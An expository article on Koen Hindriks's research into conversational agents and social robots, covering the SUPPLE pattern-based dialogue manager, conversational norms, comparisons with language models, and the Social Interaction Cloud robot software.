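# Koen Hindriks on conversational agents and the Social Interaction Cloud

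## Koen Hindriks and his aims for social machines

Koen Hindriks is Professor of Social Artificial Intelligence at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam and head of its Social AI Lab. He and his colleagues build conversational agents, programs that converse with people in speech or text, with or without a robot body. Many of their agents run on social robots. In *Hello, SIR*, his slides for a VU course taught in about 2022, Hindriks defined a social robot as one that can engage in social interaction with a human user. The group works on uses in education, healthcare and shops, and often tests its robots outside the laboratory. One of its robots, according to VU Amsterdam's *prof. dr. Koen Hindriks*, is a shopping assistant that helps customers decide what to buy.

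Much of this research concerns conversation more than the robot's body, and nearly all of it is joint work. Hindriks and Florian Kunneman designed SUPPLE, software that steers a conversation using short reusable patterns. The group also maintains the Social Interaction Cloud, which connects robots to speech, vision and language services. Hindriks has also worked with Merle Reimann and others to study robots that describe their own abilities and limits to users.

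### From agent programming to social robots

Hindriks worked on programming languages before he turned to conversation. The career timeline in his slides starts in 1996 with a PhD on agent programming languages. An agent here is a program with an explicit store of beliefs and goals, and the programmer writes rules that select an action based on both. He designed two such languages, 3APL and GOAL, according to his speaker profile for the 2016 programming conference SPLASH. In a December 2016 interview, TU Delft's *A robot friend for ill children*, he explained why this approach is useful for robots. A programmer can directly specify what the robot believes and wants, such as wanting to play a game, and decide what it should remember about a child. If it has recorded that a child likes dinosaurs, it can offer a dinosaur story at their next meeting. Hindriks continued to use GOAL after leaving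 Delft. He and Kunneman used it to build SUPPLE in *A Sequence-Based Dialog Management Framework for Co-Regulated Dialog* (2022).

From 2000 he worked in consultancy, and he has been a project manager at Accenture. He returned to academia in 2005 as an assistant professor of AI, and from 2006 was assistant and then associate professor in interactive intelligence at Delft University of Technology. The doctoral projects on his staff page there, *Koen V. Hindriks*, include Frank Kaptein's on self-explaining robots and Vincent Koeman's on self-explaining cognitive agents, so this theme predates the VU group's studies of it.

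In August 2016 Hindriks launched a spin-off company, Interactive Robotics. It developed software for controlling social robots, as well as classroom robots to teach children what current robot technology can and cannot do, according to Amsterdam Data Science's *Inaugural Lecture*. In May 2020 he told Innovation Origins that care and education were the most obvious sectors for such robots (*This is how science is going to make the robot more social*, 2020). He still owned the company at the time, so he had a commercial interest in the sectors he was recommending.

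Hindriks took up his chair at VU Amsterdam in 2018. The university's *Social AI* lists Kim Baraka, Mike Ligthart and Jiahuan Pei as assistant professors in the group and Reimann as a PhD student. Kunneman belonged to the group when he and Hindriks published SUPPLE and has since moved to Utrecht University. The Hybrid Intelligence Center provides part of the group's funding, as Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *What Can You Say to a Robot?* The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science funds this ten-year programme through the national research organisation. VU Amsterdam's *Machines with social skills*, an undated page on Hindriks's research, describes Hybrid Intelligence as the largest AI research project in Dutch history.

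### What a conversational agent has to do

Suppose a woman in her kitchen asks a voice assistant, "Can you find me something with aubergine?" The assistant replies, "I have a curry and a pasta bake. Which would you like?" She says, "The second one," and it reads out the ingredients for the pasta bake.

Several components must work in turn to produce even this much. Speech recognition converts the sound into text, usually with a confidence score. A language-understanding component then assigns the text an intent, the label for what an utterance is meant to do, which here is to request a recipe. It also picks out any entities, the pieces of information inside the utterance, such as "aubergine" here. The dialogue manager, which tracks the conversation and chooses the agent's next move, receives these labels and chooses to offer two dishes and ask for a choice. A generation component puts the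 move into words, and speech synthesis turns the words into sound.

Most of Hindriks's own work on conversation concerns the dialogue manager. *A Survey on Dialogue Management in Human-Robot Interaction* (Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues, 2024), which Hindriks co-wrote, adopted an older account of the dialogue manager with four functions. The manager keeps the context of the conversation up to date. It uses that context to interpret input. For example, the agent can interpret "the second one" only if it has a record of having just offered a curry and a pasta bake, in that order. The manager also selects what the agent says next and when. Finally, it coordinates with other modules, such as a recipe database or, on a robot, the cameras and arms.

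A mistake by one component in this chain affects the components after it. If the recogniser produces "something with a machine", the language-understanding component will find no ingredient, and the dialogue manager has to respond appropriately to a request that makes no sense.

Developers can write the manager's rules by hand, let a program learn them from data, or combine the two. Of the 68 papers on physical robots in the survey, 45 described handcrafted managers, 12 learned ones and 11 hybrids, although hybrids had become more common from 2016 onward. Reimann and colleagues found no robot whose manager was purely a neural network trained end to end. They attributed this to scarce data, the need for robustness, and the need for control where a mistake could cause harm. SUPPLE is handcrafted. By 2025 the group was also using a large language model, GPT-4, to write a robot's replies.

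### Conversational norms

Conversational norms are the expectations people share about how talk proceeds. Someone who says hello expects a hello back. A question calls for an answer, or at least some sign of why none is coming. People say goodbye before they walk off. When one speaker mishears another, both expect someone to sort it out, perhaps by saying "sorry?" or rephrasing, which is called repair.

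Kunneman and Hindriks stored what they called "basic dialog conventions" in their agent as fixed knowledge, separate from its information about cooking. They took the idea from conversation analysis, the close study of how people organise talk. In this view, one move raises an expectation about the next, but the expectation is looser than a rule. When the woman in the kitchen is asked which dish she wants, she might first ask how long the pasta bake takes, which breaks no norm. Both sides can still expect her to come back to the question about the dish, so an agent would be wrong to treat her reply as a failed answer.

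Many robots have been poorly equipped to follow the norm of repair. In their survey of 68 papers, Reimann and colleagues counted 17 in which the robot could ask a clarification question and only 10 in which it could ask the user to repeat or rephrase. The true numbers could be higher, since some papers may not have mentioned these abilities.

Conversational norms differ from moral ones. A shop robot could greet a customer, listen to her question and answer at once, politely but wrongly, that a biscuit contains no nuts. The exchange would satisfy every conversational norm above, yet it could put her in hospital if she has a nut allergy. A robot that fails to return a greeting is awkward to deal with but does little harm. The two kinds of norm can overlap, since people sometimes take an ignored greeting as an insult. But an agent that follows the conventions of talk perfectly is only easier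 to talk to, and what it tells people may still be false or unsafe.

### What Hindriks has said he wants

When TU Delft interviewed him in 2016, Hindriks was working on a robot companion for children in hospital with cancer. He said that general conversation with a robot was not possible, and that the team would build "mini conversations" for particular situations: a first introduction, a game in the playroom, a child who cannot sleep. For introductions, he would find out how people behave when they introduce themselves and then make a version that works for a robot. He hoped the conversations would seem natural and let the child take the lead, but expected something between that and a fixed script.

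He gave his inaugural lecture at the VU, *De Robot Dialogen* ("The Robot Dialogues"), on 4 October 2019. According to the advance notice from Amsterdam Data Science, he planned to ask what social interaction is, how AI can improve dialogues with robots, whether such dialogues will ever compare with human conversation, how their quality can be measured, and how much it matters whether a robot actually understands what people say. The notice does not give his conclusions. The last question is relevant to his own work because his systems use labels for intents and entities. Such a system can respond correctly to a request for an aubergine recipe without understanding what an aubergine is.

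His most ambitious technical plan has no exact date, though its main ingredients already appear in the 2019 notice. Hindriks told VU Amsterdam that the challenge was to design a Social Interaction Architecture for a "generic Personal Interactive Assistant", software that would help machines to understand people better and would run on anything from a robot to a smartphone. His guidelines were his agent technology and dual process theory, which holds that human thought has two modes. In the version made famous by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, System 1 is fast and intuitive and System 2 is slow and deliberate. For instance, a fast process could turn a robot towards whoever has just spoken, while a slow one could work out why a child keeps getting a sum wrong. This example is only an illustration, as Hindriks's short statement does not assign particular parts of the software to either system.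 The Social Interaction Cloud is also meant to serve many kinds of device.

In May 2020 he told Innovation Origins that developers often still had to program in advance what a robot could do, and that he wanted the robot to adapt to the person instead of the other way round. He hoped that within three years robots would converse much more flexibly, understand people better and respond to gestures and other signals besides words. Groups were perhaps the biggest challenge. A robot could manage one person but immediately had trouble with two, because it had no good way to decide where to direct its attention. He also mentioned a cooking assistant then in development, and a cooking assistant became the test case for SUPPLE two years later.

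The three years ended in May 2023. That December, Hindriks still described speech as imperfect and non-verbal communication as a major challenge, according to VU Amsterdam's *Koen Hindriks in Intermediair* (2023), a summary of a magazine interview. Language models have since made robots' wording less rigid. The hope about groups is harder to judge from the work described here, because each participant in the research group's 2025 study with GPT-4 spoke to the robot alone.

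In his teaching slides from about 2022, Hindriks partly answered the first question of the inaugural lecture by splitting social interaction into engagement, which concerns its quality, and co-regulation, which concerns its process. A robot improves engagement when it holds people's attention and interest better, and co-regulation when the two sides coordinate better and the person has a stronger sense of agency. Researchers might measure these improvements. He and Kunneman also used the term "co-regulation" in the title of their SUPPLE paper, where it means that user and agent can both direct the conversation.

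In a January 2024 interview with the science site NEMO Kennislink, summarised in VU Amsterdam's *Societal role of AI* (2024), Hindriks argued that robots will never really become anyone's friend or teacher and that this should not be the goal. He said that people expect a humanoid robot to be able to do what humans do, but it cannot. Six weeks earlier he had recommended robots for one-to-one maths practice. The two positions are consistent if the robot assists a teacher rather than replacing one. They are harder to reconcile with the hospital project. In 2016 he had said that the robot was not meant to replace a human friend and had compared it to an interactive cuddly toy, but he hoped to give it a capacity for empathy. By 2024 he thought an empathic relationship with a robot was impossible.

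Hindriks wants conversations with robots to run as they do between people, but he has repeatedly argued that part of a robot's value comes from its being a machine. In 2016 he observed that people tend to be more honest with a robot. In 2020 he said that children who struggle with arithmetic like a robot because it does not judge them, and in 2024 he again named freedom from judgement as an advantage of humanoid robots.

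When humanoid household robots dominated the Consumer Electronics Show in January 2026, Hindriks called the technology impressive but argued that its timelines, economics and practicality were not yet convincing (VU Amsterdam, *The household robots are coming*, 2026). His current staff profile describes his aim as AI systems that interact with people in "natural, meaningful, and responsible ways", and also lists research on conversational AI for mental health.

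Those three adjectives are broad. The group's papers give more exact aims for conversational norms and transparency, though these are the group's aims, not his alone. Hindriks comes close to them in his own 2022 slides, where he names mutual self-disclosure as a social norm for a child and a robot getting acquainted. He also lists "Be transparent" among eight qualities, but only asks students whether a social robot should have them. The aims in the papers are firmer. Kunneman and Hindriks set out to manage conversations "in a natural way" while placing as few constraints on the user as possible. Reimann and colleagues presented their 2025 study as a contribution to transparency, because a person who meets a robot for the first time has no manual to consult and cannot safely infer its abilities from its appearance or from other robots.

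## Conversation patterns and the SUPPLE dialogue manager

A conversation pattern is a short ordered list of moves, such as asking, answering or saying goodbye, that specifies who makes each one. SUPPLE uses these patterns to manage a whole conversation. The designer writes each pattern separately and SUPPLE combines them during the conversation, so the agent can return to an exchange after the user interrupts it with another.

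### What a pattern contains

A SUPPLE pattern begins with a name. After the name come pairs, each consisting of an actor (the user or the agent) and the intent that this actor should express at that point. Kunneman and Hindriks wrote their patterns in Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. Their pattern for a user who wants to know which recipes are available is a single fact:

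```
pattern([a20recipeOptions, [user, requestRecipeOptions], [agent, recipeOptions]]).
```

The user asks for the options and the agent lists them. The fact that encodes this pattern doesn't include the wording. Google's Dialogflow service matches what the user says to an intent, using example phrases from the designer. For the agent's replies, the designer adds facts such as `text(recipeInquiry, "What recipe would you like to cook?")`, which attaches a sentence to an intent. A rule can produce the sentence instead. For example, to give the next cooking instruction, the agent looks up the current recipe and step number, then fetches the matching text.

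An instruction to the agent can take the place of a pair. In the pattern for guiding someone through a recipe, the agent confirms the recipe, repeats a smaller pattern for each step, and then gives the final step, so the pattern works for a recipe of any length. Designers can also give several patterns the same name to allow for different replies. When the agent asks at the end whether the user needs anything else, one version can cover a user who says no and another a user who just says goodbye.

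### The two approaches behind SUPPLE

The patterns come from the Natural Conversation Framework, which Robert Moore developed at IBM from the findings of conversation analysis. It is a library of common exchanges, each with an example and a code, such as the "a20" in the name above. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) puts the library at more than 120 patterns. Moore kept them short to leave room for side exchanges. His framework is a guide for human designers, but it does not explain how a program could choose between patterns during a conversation.

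Kunneman and Hindriks used the Information State Update approach, which dates from 1999. The agent keeps a record of everything relevant to the conversation, including what each side has said, what the agent believes and what it still plans to do. Each new move triggers rules that update the record, which the agent then uses to choose its next move. For example, if a user picks the pasta, a rule can add "pasta" to the record, so a later question about quantities doesn't have to name the dish again.

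The approach lets each designer decide what the record should contain. In SUPPLE, the record consists of a session history, an agenda and a memory. The conversation patterns are fixed knowledge kept outside the record.

### How the engine works

The session history stores the whole conversation as sequences. A sequence is an instance of a pattern, filled in with what the two sides have done so far. When someone opens a side exchange, SUPPLE nests the new sequence inside the unfinished one, which is called sequence expansion, so the history forms a tree. A sequence is complete when its own moves, excluding any side exchanges, match its whole pattern.

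The agenda is an ordered list of pattern names that the agent uses as its plan for the task. The cooking assistant's agenda includes choosing a recipe, checking the ingredients and giving the instructions. The agent starts a new item only after it and the user have completed or abandoned every side exchange under the previous one. The memory holds the latest value of each entity, such as the recipe the user has chosen. SUPPLE also has generic patterns for greetings, farewells, repair and requests for missing details. Designers can adjust these patterns with settings such as the agent's name.

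The agent's own moves always fit the active pattern, because the engine picks them from it. Users are less predictable, and SUPPLE handles what they say in four ways:

- If the user makes the expected move, the engine adds it to the active sequence.
- If the move is unexpected but begins another pattern that can validly expand the current sequence, the engine opens that pattern as a side exchange.
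- If the move begins a pattern and no sequence is active, the engine starts a new sequence at the top level.
- If the move occurs only later in patterns, never at the start of one, it is out of place and the engine opens a repair exchange.

Repair also follows when Dialogflow cannot assign any intent to the user's words.

On its turn, the agent makes the next move in the active pattern. If it lacks the information to do so, it asks for it in a side exchange. The engine doesn't need a separate list of questions the agent has yet to answer, because the unfinished sequences in the tree already show them.

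Lines 4 to 11 of the paper's sample cooking dialogue show these mechanisms together. The last column lists the exchanges still open after each line, oldest first.

| Line | Speaker | Move | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Agent | Asks which recipe the user wants | Recipe choice |
| 5 | User | Asks how much of an ingredient is needed | Recipe choice, quantity |
| 6 | Agent | Asks which recipe the user means | Recipe choice, quantity, missing detail |
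| 7 | User | Says something that the system labels as a signal to continue the recipe | Recipe choice, quantity, missing detail, repair |
| 8 | Agent | Responds to the out-of-place move | Recipe choice, quantity, missing detail |
| 9 | User | Supplies the missing detail | Recipe choice, quantity |
| 10 | Agent | Gives the quantity | Recipe choice |
| 11 | User | Chooses a recipe | None |

At line 5 the agent expects the name of a recipe. The user's question begins a different pattern, so the agent opens a side exchange. It cannot give a quantity without knowing the dish, so it asks its own question at line 6. The signal to continue at line 7 would make sense after a cooking instruction, but none has been given and no pattern starts with that move, so the agent begins a repair. The exchanges then close in reverse order. By line 11 the agent can interpret the user's choice as the answer to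 a question it asked seven turns earlier.

The user asks about the quantity again at line 21. This time the agent finds the chosen recipe in its memory and answers at once.

Kunneman and Hindriks contrast SUPPLE with RavenClaw, a dialogue manager that Dan Bohus and Alexander Rudnicky described in 2009. RavenClaw also lets both sides take the initiative, but its designer has to specify a hierarchical plan for the interaction in advance. A SUPPLE designer writes only the short linear patterns, and the tree grows during the conversation. That should save work when users can raise many topics in any order, but the designer never sees the possible conversations laid out in one place.

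In their 2024 survey, Reimann and colleagues found that some robots already kept a stack of unfinished sequences and others followed predefined interaction patterns. SUPPLE's contribution is to combine a broad, reusable library of patterns with one general mechanism for nesting any pattern inside another.

### How students build a recipe agent

VU students use the same method in a bachelor's AI course. According to Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *Project Conversational Agents*, groups of six use Dialogflow and Moore's framework to build an assistant that helps a user find a recipe. The course overview, *Designing and Developing Your Agent*, requires ten capabilities, from greeting the user to removing search filters, and provides a database of almost 900 recipes. Students also write patterns for moves outside the task. If a user asks whether the agent has read *The Hobbit*, the agent should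 ask what the user means.

*Capability 2*, one of the course's instruction pages, takes students through a pattern for a user who will accept any suggestion. Put together, its parts give:

```
pattern([a50recipeSelect, [agent, specifyGoal], [user, requestRecommendation],
         [agent, recommend], [agent, insert(a50recipeConfirm)]]).
```

The agent asks what the user would like to cook, the user asks for a recommendation, and the agent names a dish. The last item adds to the agenda another pattern in which the agent checks whether the user likes the suggestion. Students must also give Dialogflow at least ten example phrases for the user's request, and the page suggests asking ChatGPT for ideas.

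A separate rule chooses the dish. When Dialogflow recognises the request, the rule collects the recipes that meet the user's wishes so far, picks one at random and writes its name into the agent's memory. The agent then inserts that name into "What about ...?" This is a small example of Information State Update, in which a rule changes the record in response to a dialogue move and the agent's next sentence depends on that change.

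The students write such rules in MARBEL, a successor to GOAL, the language behind SUPPLE. GOAL agents hold knowledge, beliefs and goals separately and by default drop a goal only once they have achieved it, according to the project's website, *The Home of the GOAL and MARBEL Agent Programming Languages*. Hindriks (2022) explains in *Programming Marbel Agents* that MARBEL keeps GOAL's basic elements but gives each agent a single database, with no distinction between knowledge and beliefs and no built-in goals. This probably matters little for the recipe agent, because its agenda already determines what it should do next.

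### Limits of the proof of concept

Kunneman and Hindriks showed that SUPPLE can produce the conversation they designed. They called the cooking assistant a proof of concept and said usability studies were a crucial next step. The paper provides no evidence that users find such conversations natural, or that designers work faster with patterns than with a plan like RavenClaw's.

The agent is also limited to the patterns in its library. A reasonable question that nobody anticipated leads to repair, however clearly the user phrases it. Kunneman and Hindriks hoped to extend the library by automatically analysing how sequences follow and expand one another in real conversations. The voice version also required strict turn-taking. Intent recognition usually finds only one intent per turn, so a user who says "thanks, and how much garlic?" may get a reply to only half of it.

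They left open how a designer should restrict expansions. Free nesting suits a cook who wants to ask about garlic, but a designer may want the user to answer a question about allergies before moving on to anything else. SUPPLE had no worked-out way to impose such a limit, or to respond when a user ignores it.

Stolwijk and Kunneman (2023), in *Increasing the Coverage of Clarification Responses for a Cooking Assistant*, tested Chefbot, a related system that also used Information State Update and Dialogflow but was not SUPPLE. Six people cooked a Mexican casserole at home and asked as many questions as they could. All of them finished the dish, and they gave the system a good average usability score of 82 out of 100. But it answered only 66% of their 291 questions correctly, including 76% of those about the recipe and 25% of those about cooking in general. Many of the general questions had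 no answer in its database, a gap that better tracking of the conversation would not have filled. Chefbot also sometimes confused the two kinds of question. An experimenter typed in every question, so speech recognition did not cause these errors.

### Patterns and language models

Large language models can answer a question in the middle of another exchange without a designer listing the moves in advance, and they do not need ten example phrases for each request. Kunneman and Hindriks published SUPPLE a few months before ChatGPT appeared, so their paper does not address this objection.

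In the group's 2024 survey, Reimann and colleagues gave the older case for explicit control. They saw three reasons to choose a handcrafted manager: scarce data, a narrow subject, and a need for people to see why the robot acts as it does. They suggested that language models might make up for the shortage of human–robot conversation data, but noted that these models have difficulty with situational awareness and with a robot's sensors and motors. More fluent models would not by themselves make a robot transparent or predictable.

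Moore and his colleagues have since tested seven language models on 14 of his patterns by giving them unfinished conversations and asking for the next turn. Six were small open models and the seventh was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. All were nearly perfect at answering straightforward questions. But when a user asked them to repeat what they had just said, they did so only 21% of the time, and usually rephrased it instead. They responded suitably to a closing remark such as "got it" 75% of the time, and when they failed, they mostly kept explaining. Larger models were not consistently better.

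A pattern can handle moves like these with a simple rule, and Chefbot had an intent specifically for repeating a step. Even so, the results are weak evidence against language models in general, because the test covered only single turns of text and did not include the strongest current models. Moore and colleagues also thought that better instructions or further training might fix the faults.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, note that even leading models do worse when a user reveals a task over several turns than when all the information comes at once. They trained fairly small models to reach between 92% and 100% of their single-turn performance, without hand-written patterns.

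Choosing a move explicitly can also help, if the choice is good. In *Latent-IM*, Avsian, Dokme and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller that uses a speech model's internal activity to predict which of five moves a person would make next, then steers the model towards that move. This raised the share of the model's moves that matched the human's from 34.4% to 46.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning did about as well, at 46.6%. When a language model chose the move and passed it on through a written prompt, the match rate fell to 27.6%. A low score does not always mean a bad reply, since more than one move may be suitable.

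The case for explicit control is stronger when the order of moves matters. *DialFork* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "procedural hallucination" for a conversation in which every sentence is plausible but the agent departs from the required process, for example by confirming an apartment viewing before asking which apartment the user wants to see. The paper's benchmark is designed for detecting such failures and does not measure how often models produce them.

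Debt collection in Thailand is a real case of this kind, because a caller must confirm that they are speaking to the debtor before mentioning the debt. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, argue that free-form language models cannot guarantee such an order, while hand-written flows fail when the other person says something unexpected. They wrote each procedure as an explicit set of states and trained a language model to choose the next action. The model could speak only sentences from an approved list. The person could ask common questions in almost any state, and the agent then resumed where it had left off, much as in SUPPLE. After training, the model passed 40 of 43 test scenarios on procedures it had not seen before, up from 15.

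An untrained model three times the size passed 37 with the same explicit procedures, so a more capable model may need little special training to follow them. Written rules can still be wrong. When Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues audited their shared specification, they found 11 defects. Their own tests could not detect three of these because the tests came from the same document.

Language models have trouble with unexpected behaviour too. In the persuasion tests in *DiPS* (2026), model-driven agents succeeded in 77–84% of conversations when people followed the expected script and in 47–60% when they did not. Some of that drop may be because a person who makes new demands is probably harder to persuade. The agents also produced plausible replies without following through on practical commitments, such as sending a vehicle.

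Overall, this research supports keeping explicit patterns for the moves a designer must be able to guarantee or inspect. It gives much less reason to write every phrase by hand or to reject every question outside the library. A recipe assistant needs few guarantees, except on matters such as allergies, so a model could handle much of the conversation.

Other developers now combine the two methods. *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection* (2026) describes a rule-based dialogue, built from a theory of learning, in which a language model prompts students to reflect. *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a formally defined conversation strategy guides a language model's output. The VU group's 2025 recipe agent similarly uses patterns to choose its moves and a language model to word them.

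## The Social Interaction Cloud software

The Social Interaction Cloud (SIC) is the VU group's open-source software that lets social robots use tools running elsewhere. To return a greeting, a robot has to pick up the sound, recognise it as a greeting, say something back and perhaps wave, and its own computer rarely has all the software for this. Elfaki, Abduljabbar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revolutionizing Social Robotics* that most social robots run on embedded computers, which limits their access to the advanced AI available online. With SIC, a developer who wants NAO, a small humanoid robot, to understand speech can connect it to Google's Dialogflow instead of writing a speech recogniser.

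The robot's old software is also part of the problem. The sample output in Social Interaction Cloud's *Getting started with the Nao robot* shows the part of SIC on the robot running on Python 2.7, a version of the programming language that lost official support in 2020. On the laptop, SIC needs Python 3.10 to 3.12. SIC converts messages into a form that both versions can read, so the robot can keep its old software while newer AI tools run on another machine.

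*Existential Crisis* (Medgyesy, Galas and colleagues, 2025), a VU student project that used the Social Interaction Cloud (SIC), credits the software to Thomas Orden, Mike Ligthart, Hindriks, Thomas Wiggers and Karen Chiang.

### How the parts exchange messages

A device is a physical machine, such as a robot or a laptop. The software on it consists of components, each with one job. Social Interaction Cloud's *Building Blocks of SIC* says that connecting them is like building with Lego. Sensors collect data, such as camera images. Services transform data, for instance by turning audio into text. Actuators act in the physical world, such as by moving an arm or speaking. The developer writes the application, the program that connects the components.

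Components exchange data through a Redis server, a data store that also works as a message broker, receiving messages and passing them on. Each stream of data has its own named channel. When a camera component publishes an image on its channel, Redis sends the image to every subscriber. A face detector and a video display can therefore use the same camera, and the developer can add a third subscriber without changing the camera's code.

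A message in SIC carries data, such as an image, and needs no reply. A request is an instruction to a component, such as to make the robot stand up, and the sender normally waits for a reply. By default, an application waits up to 100 seconds before it reports an error, according to Social Interaction Cloud's *Core Framework*.

Some services need several inputs at once, such as a picture and a sound from the same moment. SIC keeps up to ten recent messages from each source and combines those with timestamps no more than half a second apart. This requires reliable timestamps, but device clocks are often unreliable. The developers have marked their clock synchronisation function as unfinished and not working, although components can get the time from the Redis server instead.

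### A greeting, step by step

The tutorial Social Interaction Cloud's *Using the Dialogflow Service* includes an example in which NAO waves when someone greets it. The developer first creates an agent on Google's website and gives SIC the agent's details and a keyfile, which proves that the application may use the account. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. NAO's microphone component publishes the sound of someone saying hello.
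2. SIC's Dialogflow service receives the audio and passes it to Google.
3. Google's software returns a transcript and an intent, here `welcome_intent`, along with any entities.
4. The application checks the intent and, if it is a welcome, asks NAO to stand and play a waving animation.
5. NAO speaks the reply that the developer entered in Dialogflow.

Without the request to stand, and with a fixed reply, the last two steps look like this:

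```
if reply.intent == "welcome_intent":
    nao.motion.request(NaoqiAnimationRequest("animations/Stand/Gestures/Hey_1"), block=False)
    nao.tts.request(NaoqiTextToSpeechRequest("Hello!"))
```

People usually wave and say hello at the same time. An ordinary request is blocking, which means the application waits until the component replies that it has finished, so NAO would wave and lower its arm before speaking. Setting `block=False` makes the request non-blocking, so the application continues to the next line without waiting. Speech and movement have separate components, so NAO can start talking while its arm is still moving. The requests to stand and to wave both go to the movement component, which handles one request at a time, so NAO should be standing before it waves.

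The drawback of a non-blocking request is that the application ignores the reply, so it does not detect whether the wave worked. This hardly matters for a greeting, but a developer would want a blocking request for a robot that must reach a customer before it starts talking.

In the tutorial, Dialogflow labels what the user says, which is all it does in SUPPLE, and also acts as the dialogue manager. The developer draws the conversation as a flow chart, and Dialogflow picks the reply from it. Google also offers a version based on generative AI, but the tutorial uses the flow chart, which gives the developer more control. SIC works with either. It has no built-in conversational norms, so whether a robot returns to an interrupted question depends on the dialogue manager the developer connects.

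### From a planned cloud to a Python package

Under the more ambitious plan for the first version of SIC, many users would connect their own devices to the group's cloud and use its services. According to Social Interaction Cloud's *Architecture*, early tests of a cloud server succeeded, but the group had not settled on a permanent one, so users installed the whole system locally. Each service waited for a device to announce itself, then launched a separate copy for that device. Channel names began with the user's name, and Redis gave each user access only to their own channels.

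In version 1, connectors linked SIC to external applications, which could be written in any language with a Redis client. The older Social Interaction Cloud home page recommended the Python connector for most newcomers. There was also a connector for GOAL, the language used for SUPPLE, whose code is in the same group's repository.

The current framework is a Python package. According to Social Interaction Cloud's *Installation and Setup*, running an application only requires starting Redis, starting any services the application needs, and running the program. A connector is now an object that an application uses to control a single component, much like a remote control. This design is simpler for students who already know Python, but less open to other languages than version 1.

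The word "cloud" can be misleading, because in the standard setup Redis runs on the developer's own laptop and the only cloud services it uses are those of companies such as Google. An application that uses local models may not need any cloud services.

A local server still needs protection, because images and sound from the robot pass through it. The setup guide supplies a default password, `changemeplease`, and explains how to replace it. But it also advises developers to turn off their firewall if it blocks the robot's connection. Opening only the port that Redis uses would be safer.

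### Devices and services

The current Social Interaction Cloud documentation lists four kinds of device: NAO, Pepper, AlphaMini and desktop computers. Pepper is a wheeled humanoid about 1.2 metres tall, and AlphaMini is a small humanoid. On NAO and Pepper, an application can use the cameras, microphones and speakers, make the robot talk or move around, and set the angle of individual joints, according to Social Interaction Cloud's *Device Components*.

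Social Interaction Cloud's *How to use a service* is the main source for the services described below, and its *Google Cloud Platform* guide is the source for Google's speech recognition.

| Service | What it does | Account or payment |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogflow | Recognises speech, finds intents and entities, manages dialogue | Google project and keyfile |
| Google Speech-to-Text | Turns speech into text | Google project and keyfile |
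| Google Text-to-Speech | Turns text into speech | Keyfile and credit card |
| OpenAI Whisper | Turns speech into text | Credit card for the cloud version only |
| OpenAI ChatGPT | Writes replies | API key and credit card |
| LLM library | Connects to various language models | API key for remote models; some local ones are free |
| BERT language understanding | Finds intents and entities in text | None listed |
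| OpenCV face detection | Finds faces, fast enough for a laptop | None listed |

The LLM library and the BERT service were still on a development branch, so developers had to install them separately. With an extended version of Redis, an application can also search a collection of documents and give the relevant passages to a language model. Social Interaction Cloud's *Available services*, an earlier list, included face recognition, which gives each face an identity so that a robot can tell people apart, but the newer list has only face detection.

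### Technical users and end users

The documentation for version 1 distinguishes technical users, who write or run applications with SIC, from end users, who interact with those applications. In the greeting example, the technical user is the developer with the laptop and the end user is the person who says hello.

Open-source code helps only the developer, who can read the application and find out that it sends audio to Google, but not how Google's own models work. The person saying hello sees only a small robot, and can't know where their words go or what the robot can do with them unless someone, or the robot itself, tells them.

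Outside services also cost money. Google may require a billing account, but according to the group's guide, new users often get free credits and simple calls usually cost a negligible amount. A student demonstration should therefore cost little. A robot that listened all day in a busy shop would make far more calls, and the guide gives no estimate of what they would cost.

The greeting example also stops working if Google is unreachable or the key becomes invalid, because nothing else in it can recognise the greeting. SIC lets developers replace a service, but the replacement may not do the same job. Whisper, for instance, can produce the transcript but not the intent, so the developer would have to add another component, such as the BERT service.

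The Dialogflow tutorial tells developers to set the agent's location to the Netherlands but doesn't explain how this affects where Google processes or stores speech. Neither the tutorial nor the Google guide covers how to ask end users for consent or how long Google keeps their recordings. A developer who follows both correctly could still record people who don't know that Google is processing their voices.

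Running the models locally avoids sending speech to an outside company. In a Leiden thesis on robots for nursing homes, Nguyen built a system in which a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, captures speech and a local server handles everything from recognition to the spoken reply. SIC supports Whisper and local language models, so it allows a similar setup, but the developer has to choose it.

### Similar systems

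CAIR, a cloud system for social robots from the University of Genoa, provides ready-made conversation content as well as software connections. *Sustainable Verbal and Non-verbal Human-Robot Interaction Through Cloud Services* (Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2022) describes its roughly 3,000 topics for small talk and a library of plans that developers adapt to what their robot can physically do. CAIR should suit someone who wants a cheap robot to chat without having to design the dialogue. SIC leaves the content to the developer, which is more work but makes it a better fit for a group that studies how to design conversations.

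Microsoft's open-source Platform for Situated Intelligence is closer to SIC in purpose. *Accelerating the Development of Multimodal, Integrative-AI Systems with Platform for Situated Intelligence* (2020) presents it as a way to build systems that combine several kinds of input, such as socially interactive robots, and places more emphasis on debugging them and analysing their data. SIC helps somewhat with debugging, since each message records which component sent it. According to Social Interaction Cloud's *Getting started*, its aim is to get people started quickly by making devices and services easy to combine.

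### Evidence from use

No published paper appears to describe SIC's design in full or evaluate it. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly it passes messages, how often it fails, or whether developers work faster with it than with other software. Even Medgyesy and colleagues cite the project's wiki instead of a paper.

In their own study, the five students combined SIC with Whisper and a local version of Meta's Llama 3 language model. NAO asked twelve students from a VU robotics course a set of medical questions, once with jokes and once without. Most preferred the joking robot, though one disliked being called a potato. Both versions used SIC, so this preference is not evidence for or against the software.

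The students' technical problems are more relevant. NAO's cooling system made so much noise that they used a laptop's microphone instead of the robot's. Slow replies sometimes led to long, awkward silences. The students blamed complex prompts and limited computing power, but the program also added to the delay by waiting for 1.5 seconds of quiet before it treated an answer as finished. Earlier research that the students cite found that a gap of more than 0.7 seconds already seems long in conversation between people. NAO was therefore late before Llama had started on its reply, and neither faster models nor faster message passing would fix that.

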